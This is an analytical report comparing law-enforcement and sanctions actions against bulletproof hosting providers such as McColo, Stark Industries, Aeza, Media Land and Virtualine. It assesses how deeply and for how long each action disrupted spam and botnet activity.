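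Moving the addresses to a new autonomous system takes a little more work, because the host has to announce each block from the new system and its carriers have to accept the change. THE.Hosting could do this gradually, and on 4 August its new autonomous system was announcing only 21 blocks.

Stark's customers, unlike McColo's, kept their servers and IP addresses, so their bots did not have to locate new ones. The change mainly affected outsiders, who had to update any blocklist that identified the network by its old AS number or owner.

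### What the registry could have stopped

RIPE NCC is based in the Netherlands and has to apply EU sanctions. In December 2020, the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed to RIPE NCC that internet addresses count as economic resources, which authorities can freeze. According to RIPE NCC's *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2025)* (2025), the holder of frozen addresses can't acquire more or transfer the ones it has, but RIPE NCC does not take them back, and the holder can go on using them.

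On 16 May, AS44477 passed to PQ Hosting Plus, which was not on the EU's list. If AS44477 and its address blocks had still belonged to Stark on 20 May, RIPE NCC would have had to block their transfer to another company. KrebsOnSecurity describes PQ Hosting as sanctioned, but Recorded Future, which reproduces the list's entries, found that the EU had mentioned PQ Hosting several times without listing it. Recorded Future considers this omission a possibly critical gap.

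Recorded Future also criticises the registry, RIPE NCC, for not intervening. Neither RIPE NCC's list of frozen holders from July 2025 nor the one in its *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) includes any registered in Britain, Moldova or the Netherlands. These lists do not prove that RIPE NCC overlooked Stark, because it does not count a sanctioned company as frozen if the company's contract has ended. On 1 July 2025 it was also still investigating 90 possible matches, and it would not process their transfers in the meantime.

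RIPE NCC accepted WorkTitans as a member on 23 June, a month after the sanctions. WorkTitans was not on the sanctions list, so checking names against the list would not have kept it out. RIPE NCC would have had to find out where the company's addresses came from, which was visible in its own database, and who controlled the company.

Even if the asset freeze had come in time, it would not have taken any of Stark's servers offline. That would have required Stark's carriers to stop passing on its routing announcements, as McColo's carriers did. After 20 May, an EU carrier that knowingly kept serving Stark risked breaking the law, but the new company names let carriers argue that they were serving someone else.

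### How much the sanctions disrupted

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", with "no significant or lasting disruption". It based this on registry records, the addresses the networks were announcing and Stark's own websites, which it analysed mainly between 16 May and 24 June. These are good evidence that the business kept its network, but not of how many customers stayed, because a block of addresses looks the same from outside whether or not anyone is renting the servers behind it. Recorded Future mentions one group of attackers, which overlaps with FIN7, that was still using Stark's network in mid-2025.

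PQ Hosting warned customers after the sanctions that it could not guarantee uninterrupted service in some European countries, according to a message copied into the LowEndSpirit thread. It advised them to make backups and offered those with servers in Europe an additional server free of charge. The user who started the thread counted 33 address blocks that had gone offline within days, about 3% of the more than 1,000 that the user believed the company had at its peak. Some of the 33 may only have moved to another network. On 29 May the company promised that everything would continue without interruption under THE.Hosting, with accounts and payments carried over automatically.

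Direct measurements of malicious traffic begin three months after the sanctions. GreyNoise, a company whose sensors across the internet record scans and attempted break-ins, compared the two autonomous systems between August and November 2025. Activity from AS44477 peaked between 18 August and 15 September, dropped sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost stopped by 10 November. Activity from AS209847 began to rise on 25 August. It involved virtually identical types of scanning and attack but came from fewer addresses.

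Of the 35 VPN services GreyNoise had seen on the old network, 24 also appeared on the new one, along with nine others. Some of the 11 that left may have done so for reasons unrelated to the sanctions. GreyNoise also compared connection fingerprints, which are technical traits that depend on the sender's hardware and operating system. It found that the fingerprints on the two networks overlapped, with some missing from the new network and others appearing only there. Webhosting.today incorrectly reports them as identical and treats them as confirmation that the physical machines were the same. Different machines with the same setup can produce the same fingerprint, so the overlap supports the other evidence of continuity but would not be enough by itself.

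A reader who runs servers gave a different account in a comment under KrebsOnSecurity's September article. Malicious traffic from Stark's network had dropped considerably, the reader wrote, with no rise from its successors, and most malicious traffic now came from other hosts. The reader assumed that Stark's customers had been scared off. If the comment dates from the same month, it was written before most of the move to AS209847, and one person's server logs are a much smaller sample than GreyNoise's. Some customers may well have left, but nobody has published a count of all Stark's customers from before and after the sanctions.

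### The raids of 18 May 2026

FIOD, the Dutch tax authority's criminal investigation service, which also enforces sanctions, investigated the Dutch case. On 18 May 2026 its officers arrested two men and searched three business premises in Enschede and Almere and two data centres, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. They seized more than 800 servers, laptops, phones and business records. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which cites the newspaper de Volkskrant for the date of the arrests, identifies the men as Zinad, 57, and Andrey Nesterenko, 39, the founder of MIRhosting.

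FIOD announced the operation only on Friday 22 May, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). Some later accounts confuse the two dates. For example, webhosting.today places the raids on 22 May. NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, confirms that the arrests took place on the Monday.

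Investigators suspect both men of making economic resources available to parties under EU sanctions, an offence under the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977. *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie, describes the allegations that Zinad's company acted as a front for the sanctioned parties and that Nesterenko's connected its servers to the internet. FIOD calls the front company, WorkTitans, newly established, but it was six years old by then, so this can only be true of its hosting business.

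THE.Hosting's customers learned of the loss before the public did, but did not learn its cause. KrebsOnSecurity reproduces a message telling them that the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered. In an email quoted in the LowEndSpirit thread, the company blamed "a technical incident" for the complete loss of its Dutch infrastructure, one of its main sites. It had already created a replacement server in another country for each affected customer and extended the rental period as compensation. It had also stopped taking orders for the Netherlands, Germany and six other countries.

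### The denials and the state of the case

Nesterenko told KrebsOnSecurity that MIRhosting does not support cybercrime or sanctions evasion, and told de Volkskrant that he ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions took effect. He also said the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions. WorkTitans first appears in the registry on 28 May, eight days after the sanctions, and PQ Hosting's announcement gave 29 May as the date of the transfer. Neither date rules out an earlier private sale of the machines, but Nesterenko does not seem to have published any documents showing one. Zinad has not answered journalists' questions. The Dutch police did not arrest the brothers, who deny working for any security service.

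MIRhosting says that it gave WorkTitans only space, power and a network connection, and had no access to the data on the servers. This defence resembles the neutral-service argument that failed for CyberBunker's leader. But the Dutch suspicion depends less on what customers did with the servers than on whether the suspects knowingly supplied a sanctioned party. If they did, prosecutors may not need to connect them with any particular attack.

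The attacks are also in dispute. Modderkolk and Moltke (2026) investigated the two companies for de Volkskrant in *Hoe een adviseur en een concertpianist uit Nederland pro-Russische hackers hielpen*. They saw a confidential technical overview of pro-Russian attacks on Danish public bodies between 13 and 19 November 2025, the week of Denmark's municipal elections, in which the networks used most were those of WorkTitans and MIRhosting. Paganini (2026), in *Dutch authorities dismantle hosting network allegedly used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, quotes another of their findings, that some addresses NoName057(16) had used for attacks passed from Stark to WorkTitans. If the group was still using those addresses after the transfer, this would be the clearest sign that it stayed through the change of name.

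MIRhosting responded with a review of its own traffic from October and November 2025. It had detected 4,468 anomalies typical of denial-of-service attacks, all of them incoming. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified these data. Even if accurate, they may not rule out that the network was used for attacks. A control server sends very little traffic, as McColo's did, and a website can be overwhelmed by requests from many sources that are each too small to look unusual. The overview behind the newspaper's claim is not public, so outsiders cannot check which kind of use it recorded.

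The investigation was still under way in June 2026, and neither MIRhosting nor its founder had been convicted of anything.

### After the seizure

More than 100 address blocks, containing over 25,000 addresses, disappeared from THE.Hosting's autonomous system in the days after the raids, according to the LowEndSpirit thread. The missing servers were probably only part of the reason, because MIRhosting also suspended its services to WorkTitans as a precaution. KrebsOnSecurity reports that WorkTitans had no other connection to the internet. If so, the network lost its only upstream provider in the same week as its machines. The promise of replacement servers abroad suggests that at least some of THE.Hosting's other sites were still reachable by another route.

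Those sites kept the business going only briefly. THE.Hosting then told all customers that it was permanently ending its services because of "force majeure", had disabled new orders and renewals, and would delete their accounts and data. *The.Hosting — всё*, a post on the Russian technology site Habr, reproduces the message, which users had received by 23 June.

The LowEndSpirit thread predicted another change of name, reasonably, because PQ Hosting had also declared in May 2025 that it no longer existed. But in 2025 the company moved its customers to the new brand automatically, while in 2026 it told them to retrieve their data and offered no replacement service. No successor has been publicly identified, though the operators may have started again with new customers or under a name that nobody has yet connected with them. There is also no sign that the Dutch operation affected UFO Hosting,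 which had taken over the Russian part of the network a year earlier.

No one appears to have published measurements of malicious traffic from the network after 18 May 2026, or a comparison of NoName057(16)'s attacks before and after that date. In an earlier operation, in July 2025, police forces coordinated by Europol took down about 100 servers that the group had apparently rented, but the group still disrupted the French postal service over Christmas. The Next Web infers from the 800 servers seized in 2026 that the group had quickly rebuilt its capacity. But those servers belonged to a hosting business with many customers, and it is unclear how many the group was using.

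### Twelve days' warning and none

The EU and the Dutch investigators acted against much the same network a year apart, with very different results.

| | EU sanctions, May 2025 | Dutch raids, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Names leaked 12 days before; first transfers 40 days before | No sign that the operators knew the date |
| What the authorities took | Froze the assets of Stark and the brothers, and banned payments to them from the EU; no servers | More than 800 servers and the companies' records; two arrests |
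| Interruption for customers | Some addresses offline for an unknown time; most service apparently continued | Dutch servers lost with their data; replacements offered within four days; whole service closed weeks later |
| New name | THE.Hosting, after nine days | None known |

The leak explains only part of the failure in 2025. PQ Hosting Plus appeared in the registry five days after the leak, which suggests a direct response. But the Russian addresses had started moving four weeks before the leak, to a company founded in February. Recorded Future thinks the brothers may have expected sanctions by April. They could also have separated their Russian business for some other reason, and the registry records do not show why they did it.

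The operators still had more than 800 servers in two Dutch data centres when FIOD arrived in 2026, although publicity had given them every reason to expect trouble. Recorded Future and KrebsOnSecurity had both described WorkTitans' role the previous summer, and de Volkskrant had been trying to reach Zinad since October. Emptying two data centres is slow, expensive and hard to explain to customers, whereas changing the holder of an address block takes only a database entry. With a few days' warning of the seizure, though, the operators could at least have copied the data elsewhere.

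The raids nevertheless depended on the sanctions. The Dutch suspects are alleged to have supplied a business the EU had listed, and are not accused of carrying out attacks themselves. Before 20 May 2025, renting rack space to Stark was not a sanctions offence. Recorded Future called the sanctions largely ineffective that August, which was true of their effect on the network, but they had already provided the legal basis for seizing the servers.

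## Aeza, Media Land and Virtualine, 2025–2026: sanctions, house arrest and a domain seizure

Dutch investigators could seize servers used by Stark Industries and Zservers, a host that allegedly supported the LockBit ransomware gang, because they were in Dutch data centres. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers that week, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. Aeza and Media Land, which came under sanctions later that year, operate from Russia, and no Western police force appears to have seized their servers. Aeza moved part of its network to new companies within days. Media Land's service failed only after a Russian court placed its operator under house arrest. The FBI seized the web domain of a third host, Virtualine,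 in October 2026, but at least one of its customers' sites was still running when the US authorities announced the seizure.

### Aeza's new companies

Aeza had survived two setbacks before the sanctions. In 2024 researchers linked it to Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation network, and the British hosting company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza. Aeza then turned to the German carrier aurologic, according to Recorded Future's analysis of that carrier (2025). In April 2025 Russian security officers raided Aeza's headquarters in St Petersburg. The authorities arrested two of its founders over their alleged part in running BlackSprut, a darknet drug market that Aeza hosted.

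On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Aeza and several related companies, freezing their American assets and barring Americans from dealing with them. That evening Smart Digital Ideas, a Belgrade company, appeared in RIPE NCC's database. Within 24 hours of the sanctions, Aeza had begun reassigning its American address resources to Smart Digital Ideas. Hypercore, a British company, appeared on 3 July and received a block of 256 addresses from Smart Digital Ideas the next day.

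On 7 July Smart Digital Ideas obtained its own autonomous system. A company that is not a member of RIPE NCC needs a member to sponsor such a request, and Aeza International, one of the companies the Treasury had just sanctioned, sponsored this one. RIPE NCC probably had no legal duty to refuse, since the sanctions were American and not European.

The largest documented move came two weeks later. On 20 July, Silent Push, a company that sells early warnings of cyberattacks, noticed address ranges moving from Aeza's AS210644 to AS211522, which Hypercore had received ten days earlier. By the time Silent Push published its findings, AS211522 contained more than 2,100 addresses. Silent Push suspected that Aeza had either renamed itself or handed the addresses to a close ally.

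Nobody seems to have published the share of Aeza's addresses that moved. Recorded Future reported that about 50% of Aeza International's address blocks reached the internet through aurologic, a German carrier, in autumn 2025. Aeza was therefore still using its old network months after the sanctions, and had moved only some of its addresses. Aurologic's chief executive had argued on public forums that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer, that there was little abuse and that aurologic complied with German law. Britain also sanctioned Aeza International in September, but American and British sanctions do not bind a German carrier as EU sanctions would.

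The replacement network did not last as long as the original. Hypercore's AS211522 has not been visible in routing data from the carrier Hurricane Electric since 27 February 2026, and it is unclear where its addresses went. A second Aeza system, AS216246, still had 10,752 addresses and 2,693 hosted domains in a mid-2026 copy of IPinfo's *Autonomous System details*. Hurricane Electric lists AS216246 as a direct neighbour of Hypercore's system, and the sanctions database OpenSanctions lists both Hypercore and Aeza International as assets of a party under British sanctions. Both details fit the suspicion that Hypercore was Aeza under another name.

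Botnet operators were still renting from Aeza a year after the American sanctions. Spamhaus (2026) counted 204 new botnet control servers there between January and June 2026, compared with 214 in the previous six months. The total across all networks fell by 30%, to 14,952, so Aeza's share rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. Aeza had not become a marginal host, but both periods came after the sanctions, so these figures do not show whether it lost customers in July 2025. Stark Industries ranked second among all networks in the same count, with 931 new control servers despite the EU sanctions, though the count mostly covers the months before the Dutch raids.

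### Media Land's operator disappears

Alexander Volosovik, a Russian who sold hosting on criminal forums as "yalishanda", ran Media Land. He offered a fast-flux service on rented proxy servers. On 19 November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Media Land and its affiliates, accusing them of supporting several ransomware groups. The fast-flux service was still operating five months later, when Intel 471 counted 2,240 active customer domains on it.

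In late April 2026 a user of the Exploit forum complained that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, of an appeal against a Moscow district court's order placing him under house arrest. The case concerned illegal payment instruments and related fraud. House arrest would explain why he stopped serving customers. But the charges, as Intel 471 describes them, were not about hosting, and there is no sign that Western sanctions or investigators prompted the case.

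The next Western measures came more than two months after the outage. The EU imposed sanctions on Volosovik, Media Land and its affiliate ML Cloud on 13 July. The next day American prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment accusing Volosovik and two other Russians of taking part in attacks that cost victims in 21 states $62 million. The State Department offered $10 million for information about the three. These measures may make it harder for Volosovik to return to business, but they cannot have caused the failure in April.

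### What happened to 2,240 domains

Intel 471 looked up the same 2,240 customer domains again in June and found 1,439 still active. Of those, 1,156 (80%) still pointed to addresses that it attributed to Volosovik. The other 283 had moved, 84 of them to Cloudflare.

| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share of the April total |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to known Volosovik addresses | 1,156 | 52% |
| Pointing to Cloudflare | 84 | 4% |
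| Pointing to other providers | 199 | 9% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Ordinary turnover could account for the loss of the 801 domains, so it can't simply be attributed to the outage. Criminal domains do not last long, because registrars suspend them, blocklists make them useless, and their owners let short registrations lapse. If 20% of such domains normally disappear each month, 64% will be left after two months, which is the proportion Intel 471 found. The true monthly rate is unknown. To isolate the outage's effect, Intel 471 would have needed a comparison, such as domains at a similar host that was still working or an earlier two-month count of Volosovik's customers.

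The method also cannot detect growth, because it follows a fixed list of domains and the count can only stay the same or fall. If customers had replaced all 801 lost domains with new ones on the same service, the business would have been as large in June as in April, but the count would still have fallen by 36%.

The 80% of domains that did not move are better evidence, because they show that nobody had dismantled the proxy network. Intel 471 had traced the domains to 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies, including 29 at the Russian company Sprinthost. House arrest did not affect the contracts for those machines. But a domain can point to an address where nothing useful is running, so some of the 1,156 sites may not have worked. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been maintaining part of the service, or that customers were using proxies set up before the outage that no longer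 needed the operator's attention. Repeated lookups might distinguish the two, since the addresses of an actively managed fast-flux service would keep changing.

The 283 other domains may not all have left Volosovik's servers either, since some may have moved to machines of his that Intel 471 had not identified. Intel 471 takes the 84 domains at Cloudflare as a sign that some customers preferred an established company to another underground host, despite the greater risk of detection. That may be true of some customers, but others may have used Cloudflare only as a reverse proxy, without moving their websites.

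Intel 471 sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in showing that criminal hosts survive and need tracking. The 80% figure also depends on the company's own list of Volosovik's addresses, which outsiders cannot easily check. Even so, Intel 471 has published the only attempt to follow Media Land's customers after the outage.

### Former resellers open their own services

Volosovik's absence gave his former partners a chance to compete for his customers. A seller called reming, allegedly one of his resellers, launched a separate fast-flux service after the outage. It cost $80 for one domain, and reming promised better reliability than existing services at the same price. Intel 471 found hundreds of domains on it, many used for phishing against banks and cryptocurrency companies.

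A second seller, fluxy, ran a service called VIP FAST FLUX on infrastructure that partly overlapped with Volosovik's. Intel 471 considers fluxy a possible associate or reseller, but says fluxy may have been only a customer. A third service, OtusCloud, takes orders for servers and domain names through an automated Telegram account. One of the oldest competitors, ccweb, appears to have stopped selling openly in mid-2025. Intel 471 does not know why, but suspects that action against other hosts may have played a part.

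Intel 471 concludes that arrests, sanctions and seizures are breaking up a market once dominated by a few veterans, and that demand is moving to smaller hosts instead of disappearing. Reming fits this account well, but fluxy and Otus fit it less well. Fluxy opened in late March, about a month before the outage, and Otus had been advertising since December 2023, so neither started because of Volosovik's troubles, though both may have gained from them.

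The domain count does not resolve this either, because Intel 471 names Cloudflare, the Russian company Reg.ru and a provider called Great Flower as the main destinations but does not say how many domains went to reming or fluxy. Some could have gone there without being recognised, since fluxy's service rents machines from several hosting companies and a lookup would return one of those companies' names. There is good evidence that former partners can set up a replacement quickly, but only weak evidence of how much of Media Land's business they took.

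Intel 471 expects small new hosts to be less resilient and more careless about security at first, which would give investigators a better chance of mapping their networks.

### Virtualine loses its shop front

Virtualine was much more active than its size suggested. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, cites estimates by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Virtualine received almost a fifth of the crime-linked money that TRM traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments Virtualine received, and a sextortion scheme for nearly 17%. Spamhaus found 382 new control servers on Virtualine's network in the first half of the year, the fifth-highest number anywhere.

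On 27 October 2026 American prosecutors and the FBI announced that they had seized virtualine.net under a court order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes Virtualine's boast that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". Since March it had advertised an "additional protection plan". If the police asked about a customer, it would move the customer's server to a shell company with no apparent connection to Virtualine and switch the server back on. The authorities did not name the operators or announce charges.

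Virtualine.net was the host's sales website, where customers could find its services and payment options. When the authorities seize a domain, its name leads to a police notice instead of the owner's website. The customers' servers have their own IP addresses and usually their own domain names, so a bot that gets commands from a server at Virtualine doesn't need to look up virtualine.net. In the Avalanche case, by contrast, the authorities blocked the domain names that the bots looked up.

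Losing a shop still does some damage, because new customers may not find the host and existing ones may need another way to pay. Existing customers also have to decide whether someone who contacts them under the old name is the operator or a police officer. But a host can register another domain in minutes and announce it on the forums where it already advertises. Virtualine may not have needed a new one, since Spamhaus identifies its network by a different domain, virtualine.org. It is unclear whether customers could use that site or whether the authorities seized it too.

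TRM warned that a domain seizure "does not, by itself, establish that the operator has stopped working", and the Justice Department's announcement supports that warning. Virtualine had helped a forum that sold sexual images of adults and children build a new site for uploading and downloading them, and prosecutors wrote that Virtualine was hosting that site "to this day". Taking all of Virtualine's servers offline would have required the companies that housed them or carried their traffic to act. One such carrier in 2025 was aurologic, which Recorded Future identified as an upstream provider for both Virtualine and Aeza.

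### Fifty servers in Limburg

Virtualine may have lost servers on the same day. Gore-Langton's *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (2026) reports that Dutch police took about 50 machines belonging to a bulletproof host from a data centre in the south of the Netherlands and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. The police did not name the host, and Gore-Langton found no confirmation of a link with Virtualine. Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026) reports that the FBI and German police took part in the investigation and seized cryptocurrency. Dutch and German authorities had also helped the FBI act against Virtualine, so the two announcements probably concern the same company.

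CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026), a Russian trade press report, goes further, saying that Virtualine lost most of its servers. No authority appears to have said this. Even if all 50 machines were Virtualine's, the count would not show how much of its business they supported, because one physical machine can run many virtual servers.

Any measurement of the seizure's effect will also need to account for an earlier decline. Spamhaus separately lists the control servers that stay active on a network, as a sign of how well the network handles complaints. Virtualine's count had already fallen from 67 in the second half of 2025 to 16 in the first half of 2026, months before the FBI acted. Comparing a November 2026 count with the 67 would attribute to the seizure a decline that had mostly happened before it.

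The only published trace of the network since then comes from StealC, malware that steals passwords. In June 2026 police and Microsoft dismantled hundreds of servers and domains belonging to StealC and other malware. The operators rebuilt, and police took down more than 100 StealC servers in the week of 12 November (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine. The servers may have kept working there for two weeks after Virtualine lost its domain. But they may have moved before the November takedown, and investigators could have identified them from records obtained in October. By early December nobody appeared to have published a count of Virtualine's remaining addresses or control servers.

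## Why some takedowns cut deeper and lasted longer than others

More than a month after the FBI seized Virtualine's domain, nobody had published a count of how many servers the company still had. Most takedowns since 2008 have similar gaps in their records. Researchers measured both the fall in activity and the recovery only for McColo, 3FN and Real Host, when they could count spam every day. The internal accounts of the host MaxiDed, which Dutch police seized, help fill these gaps. So do studies of several rounds of police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which estimated each time how many attacks would have happened without the intervention.

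### The cases side by side

| Takedown | What the host lost | Preparation | Measured fall | Recovery time | Route of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Both carriers | Years of complaints; carriers acted within days of seeing the evidence | Total spam, 60–70% | About four months | New control servers; growth of rival botnets |
| 3FN, June 2009 | Carriers, access to its machines, addresses, funds | Length unknown; judge signed within a day | Total spam, 15–30% | Under a week to under a month | New control servers at other providers |
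| Real Host, August 2009 | Its connection | Unknown | Total spam, 38% | Two to three days | Probably new control servers |
| Avalanche, November 2016 | 260 servers and over 800,000 domain names; five arrests | Four years | Not measured | Not rebuilt by early 2020 | None for blocked infections; unclear for most customers |
| CyberBunker, September 2019 | Building, servers and staff | Five years | Not measured | Business ended; customers not measured | Some sites had moved before the raid |
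| Stark Industries, May 2025 | Use of its EU assets, payments from the EU | Length unknown; names leaked 12 days before | Not measured | Most service apparently uninterrupted | Same network under new company names |
| Aeza, July 2025 | American assets and business | Unknown | Not measured | First transfers within a day; customers not measured | Some addresses passed to new companies |
| Media Land, April 2026 | Its operator, under house arrest | No known link to Western action | Customer domains, 36% in two months, including normal turnover | Not measured | Most surviving domains stayed; former partners sold rival services |
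| THE.Hosting (formerly Stark), May 2026 | More than 800 servers, a carrier; two arrests | Unknown | Not measured | Closed within weeks | No known successor |
| Virtualine, October 2026 | Sales website, possibly about 50 servers | Unknown | Not measured | Not measured | At least one customer's site stayed online |

The figures in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the takedowns. The spam figures count messages. The Media Land figure counts domain names on a fixed list that could only shrink, so its 36% does not mean that the outage did more damage than the 3FN order. A host's permanent closure also doesn't mean that its customers stopped operating. 3FN never reopened, but its best-known customer, Cutwail, was sending spam again within days.

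### Concentration explains the depth of the fall

McColo and 3FN make the best comparison. Both were Californian hosts, they went offline less than seven months apart, and Google measured the effect on spam each time. Spam fell 70% after McColo's takedown and 30% after 3FN's. The court order took far more from 3FN than the two carriers had taken from McColo, so thoroughness cannot explain why spam fell further after McColo's takedown.

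The number of botnets at each host can explain why taking down McColo had a greater effect than taking down 3FN. Clayton counts six major botnets with control servers at McColo. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* cites Marshal8e6 research that attributed as much as 90% of all spam to a handful of botnets. The article names three of the most prolific as McColo customers. 3FN mattered mainly to one botnet.

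Concentration does not explain how long the effect lasted. The loss of Real Host reduced spam more than the loss of 3FN did, but for only two or three days. Recoveries became much faster, even allowing for how far spam fell each time. Spam regained about half a percentage point of its pre-takedown level per day after McColo, at least one point per day after 3FN by Google's figures, and between 13 and 19 points per day after Real Host.

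Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) describes "diminishing returns" from closing malicious hosts in 2009, and reports that the anti-spam community turned to attacking botnets directly. Microsoft's *FTC kills porn/spam ISP* describes shorter and shorter recoveries, and attributes them to spammers making their systems more resilient. However, the two shutdowns in 2009 mainly affected the same botnet, Cutwail, so the recoveries may instead have been shorter because its operators were better at replacing servers than McColo's customers were.

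### Surprise, and how much the authorities took

Comparing the two actions against Stark's network cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of seizing equipment. The operators had warning of the EU sanctions but apparently not of the Dutch raids. However, the sanctions would have left the servers running even if nobody had leaked the names.

Surprise seems to help when the authorities are about to take something that the operator could otherwise move or copy, but it does much less against customers who can rent a server elsewhere. Aeza had no known warning of the American sanctions, but it kept its network and could start moving addresses to new companies within a day. 3FN's staff had no warning and lost everything at once, yet the Cutwail botnet soon returned.

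Avalanche is the obvious example of removing many resources at once, since the authorities seized servers and domain names and arrested suspects on the same day. The operation also had almost every other advantage, including four years of preparation and later rounds of domain blocking. Nobody measured the customers' crimes before and after, so the case doesn't establish which of these advantages mattered most.

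Comparing the Avalanche and 3FN takedowns suggests that what authorities remove matters more than how much. The 3FN order covered the host's buildings, carriers, addresses and money, all of which a botnet operator could find at another host. The Avalanche action also blocked the domain names that infected computers used to find their control servers, which a customer could not replace by renting a new server.

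### When bots have another way to reconnect

Srizbi and Rustock lost their control servers at McColo on the same afternoon. Rustock recovered and Srizbi largely did not, although Rustock should have been more vulnerable. Its malware had its servers' addresses written into it, while Srizbi's could compute new domain names to try.

What happened to Srizbi and Rustock depended on what other people did in the two weeks after the takedown. Srizbi's malware had fallback domains that gave its operators a chance to recover, but defenders who understood the fallback could buy up the domains themselves, as FireEye did. Estonian providers also took Srizbi's new servers offline. A new carrier, however, briefly put Rustock's old addresses back online.

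Losing their old addresses hurt even the operators who came back. Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect many more computers with malware that did not depend on McColo's network, and warned that this would bring a wave of new malicious email and hacked websites. Stark's customers avoided this problem in 2025 because their addresses kept working when the company changed its name.

Srizbi also offers the clearest evidence that continued effort makes a takedown last. The bots received no commands while FireEye was buying domains, and the operators regained contact as soon as it stopped. The Avalanche coalition avoided this by renewing its blocks. No one knows how quickly Avalanche's customers would have recovered their bots without the renewals, because the authorities left no comparable group of domains open. Renewing a block also affects only existing infections. The evidence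 on repeated action against a market that keeps attracting new sellers comes from the attack-selling websites.

### How much spam did the McColo shutdown prevent?

The total activity a takedown prevents depends on both how far activity falls and how long it takes to recover. If activity falls by a fraction *d* and then returns in a straight line over *T* days, the shortfall shrinks steadily from *d* to zero and averages *d* ÷ 2. The takedown therefore prevents *d* × *T* ÷ 2 days' worth of normal activity.

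For McColo, *d* was about 0.6. Google saw the seven-day average return to its old level in the second half of March 2009. Taking 21 March as the date, recovery took 130 days from the disconnection. The result is 0.6 × 130 ÷ 2, or 39 days' worth of spam, though other reasonable assumptions change it considerably.

| Assumption | Days' worth of spam avoided |
|---|---|
| 60% fall, straight-line return over 130 days | 39 |
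| 50% fall, same return | 33 |
| 75% fall, same return | 49 |
| 60% fall, no recovery for two weeks, then a straight line | 43 |
| 60% fall, rapid early recovery as in MessageLabs' figures | 24 |
| 60% fall, but spam would have grown by 0.3% of its November level each day | 64 |
| 60% fall, but spam would have grown by 1% of its November level each day | 124 |

Estimates of the fall in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 50% to 75%, according to eWeek's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise again about two weeks after the shutdown.

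A quick early recovery greatly reduces the total shortfall, because spam is furthest below its old level in the first weeks. MessageLabs saw spam at about two thirds of its old level by the end of November, at 80–90% in late January, and fully recovered in February. If spam initially fell by 60% and recovered fully in mid-February, the total shortfall is only 24 days' worth of spam at the old level. Google's figures are much closer to a straight-line recovery. After a 70% fall, a straight line would put spam at 71% of its old level on 26 January, while Google's figures put it at about 77%. Including this point reduces the total from 46 days to 42.

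Growth matters even more. If, without the shutdown, spam had grown each day by 0.3% of its November level, there would have been 39% more of it by 21 March. The shutdown would then have prevented another 25 days' worth by that date, and spam would still have been 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. Google reported growth of 0.3% a day for the third quarter of 2008 and 1% a day for the first, but it also described spam as relatively constant just before the shutdown. The higher estimates therefore assume that growth would have resumed that winter even without the shutdown.

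None of these totals shows how much spam people were spared from reading, because blocklists would have stopped many of the missing messages anyway.

By the same formula, the 3FN order prevented between half a day's and 4.5 days' worth of spam, and the loss of Real Host prevented about half a day's worth. McColo's closure prevented at least five times as much as either, even under the least favourable assumption in the table.

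### MaxiDed's suppliers and profits

All three of these hosts ran their own networks, so one disconnection could stop everything on them. MaxiDed rented servers from 394 other companies and, according to its seized database, depended little on any one of them. Noroozian and colleagues found that 15 suppliers provided half of the servers that customers rented with permission for abuse, and 57 provided 80%. Investigators could have approached the top 15, but the merchants who sold through MaxiDed could have switched to the hundreds of others. The two leading merchants shared only five of the top 15, so those suppliers probably offered nothing hard to find elsewhere.

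Most suppliers would also have been hard to identify from outside. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of servers against the public address records and found signs of a reseller in only 24% of cases, and no mention of MaxiDed in any.

Merchants on MaxiDed listed 14,931 server packages that explicitly allowed abuse, and customers bought only about a fifth of them, which left plenty of spare supply. Two of the 14 merchants offered 89% of these packages, so they would have been better targets than any single supplier. But their names appeared only in MaxiDed's internal records, and closing MaxiDed did not stop them from selling through another marketplace.

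Losing a single server cost customers little. About 19% of those renting for the riskiest purpose, sending traffic with forged addresses, lost their server before the rental period ended. They typically lost six days of use, worth about $35 at the median price of $174 a month. They also had to set up a new server, but the lost rent itself was hardly a deterrent.

MaxiDed's own finances look more fragile. Its recorded profit left out the cost of staff and offices, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. A 9% rise in its recorded costs over seven years would have wiped out the profit. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a credible threat of prosecution might raise costs by forcing the company to hide more carefully.

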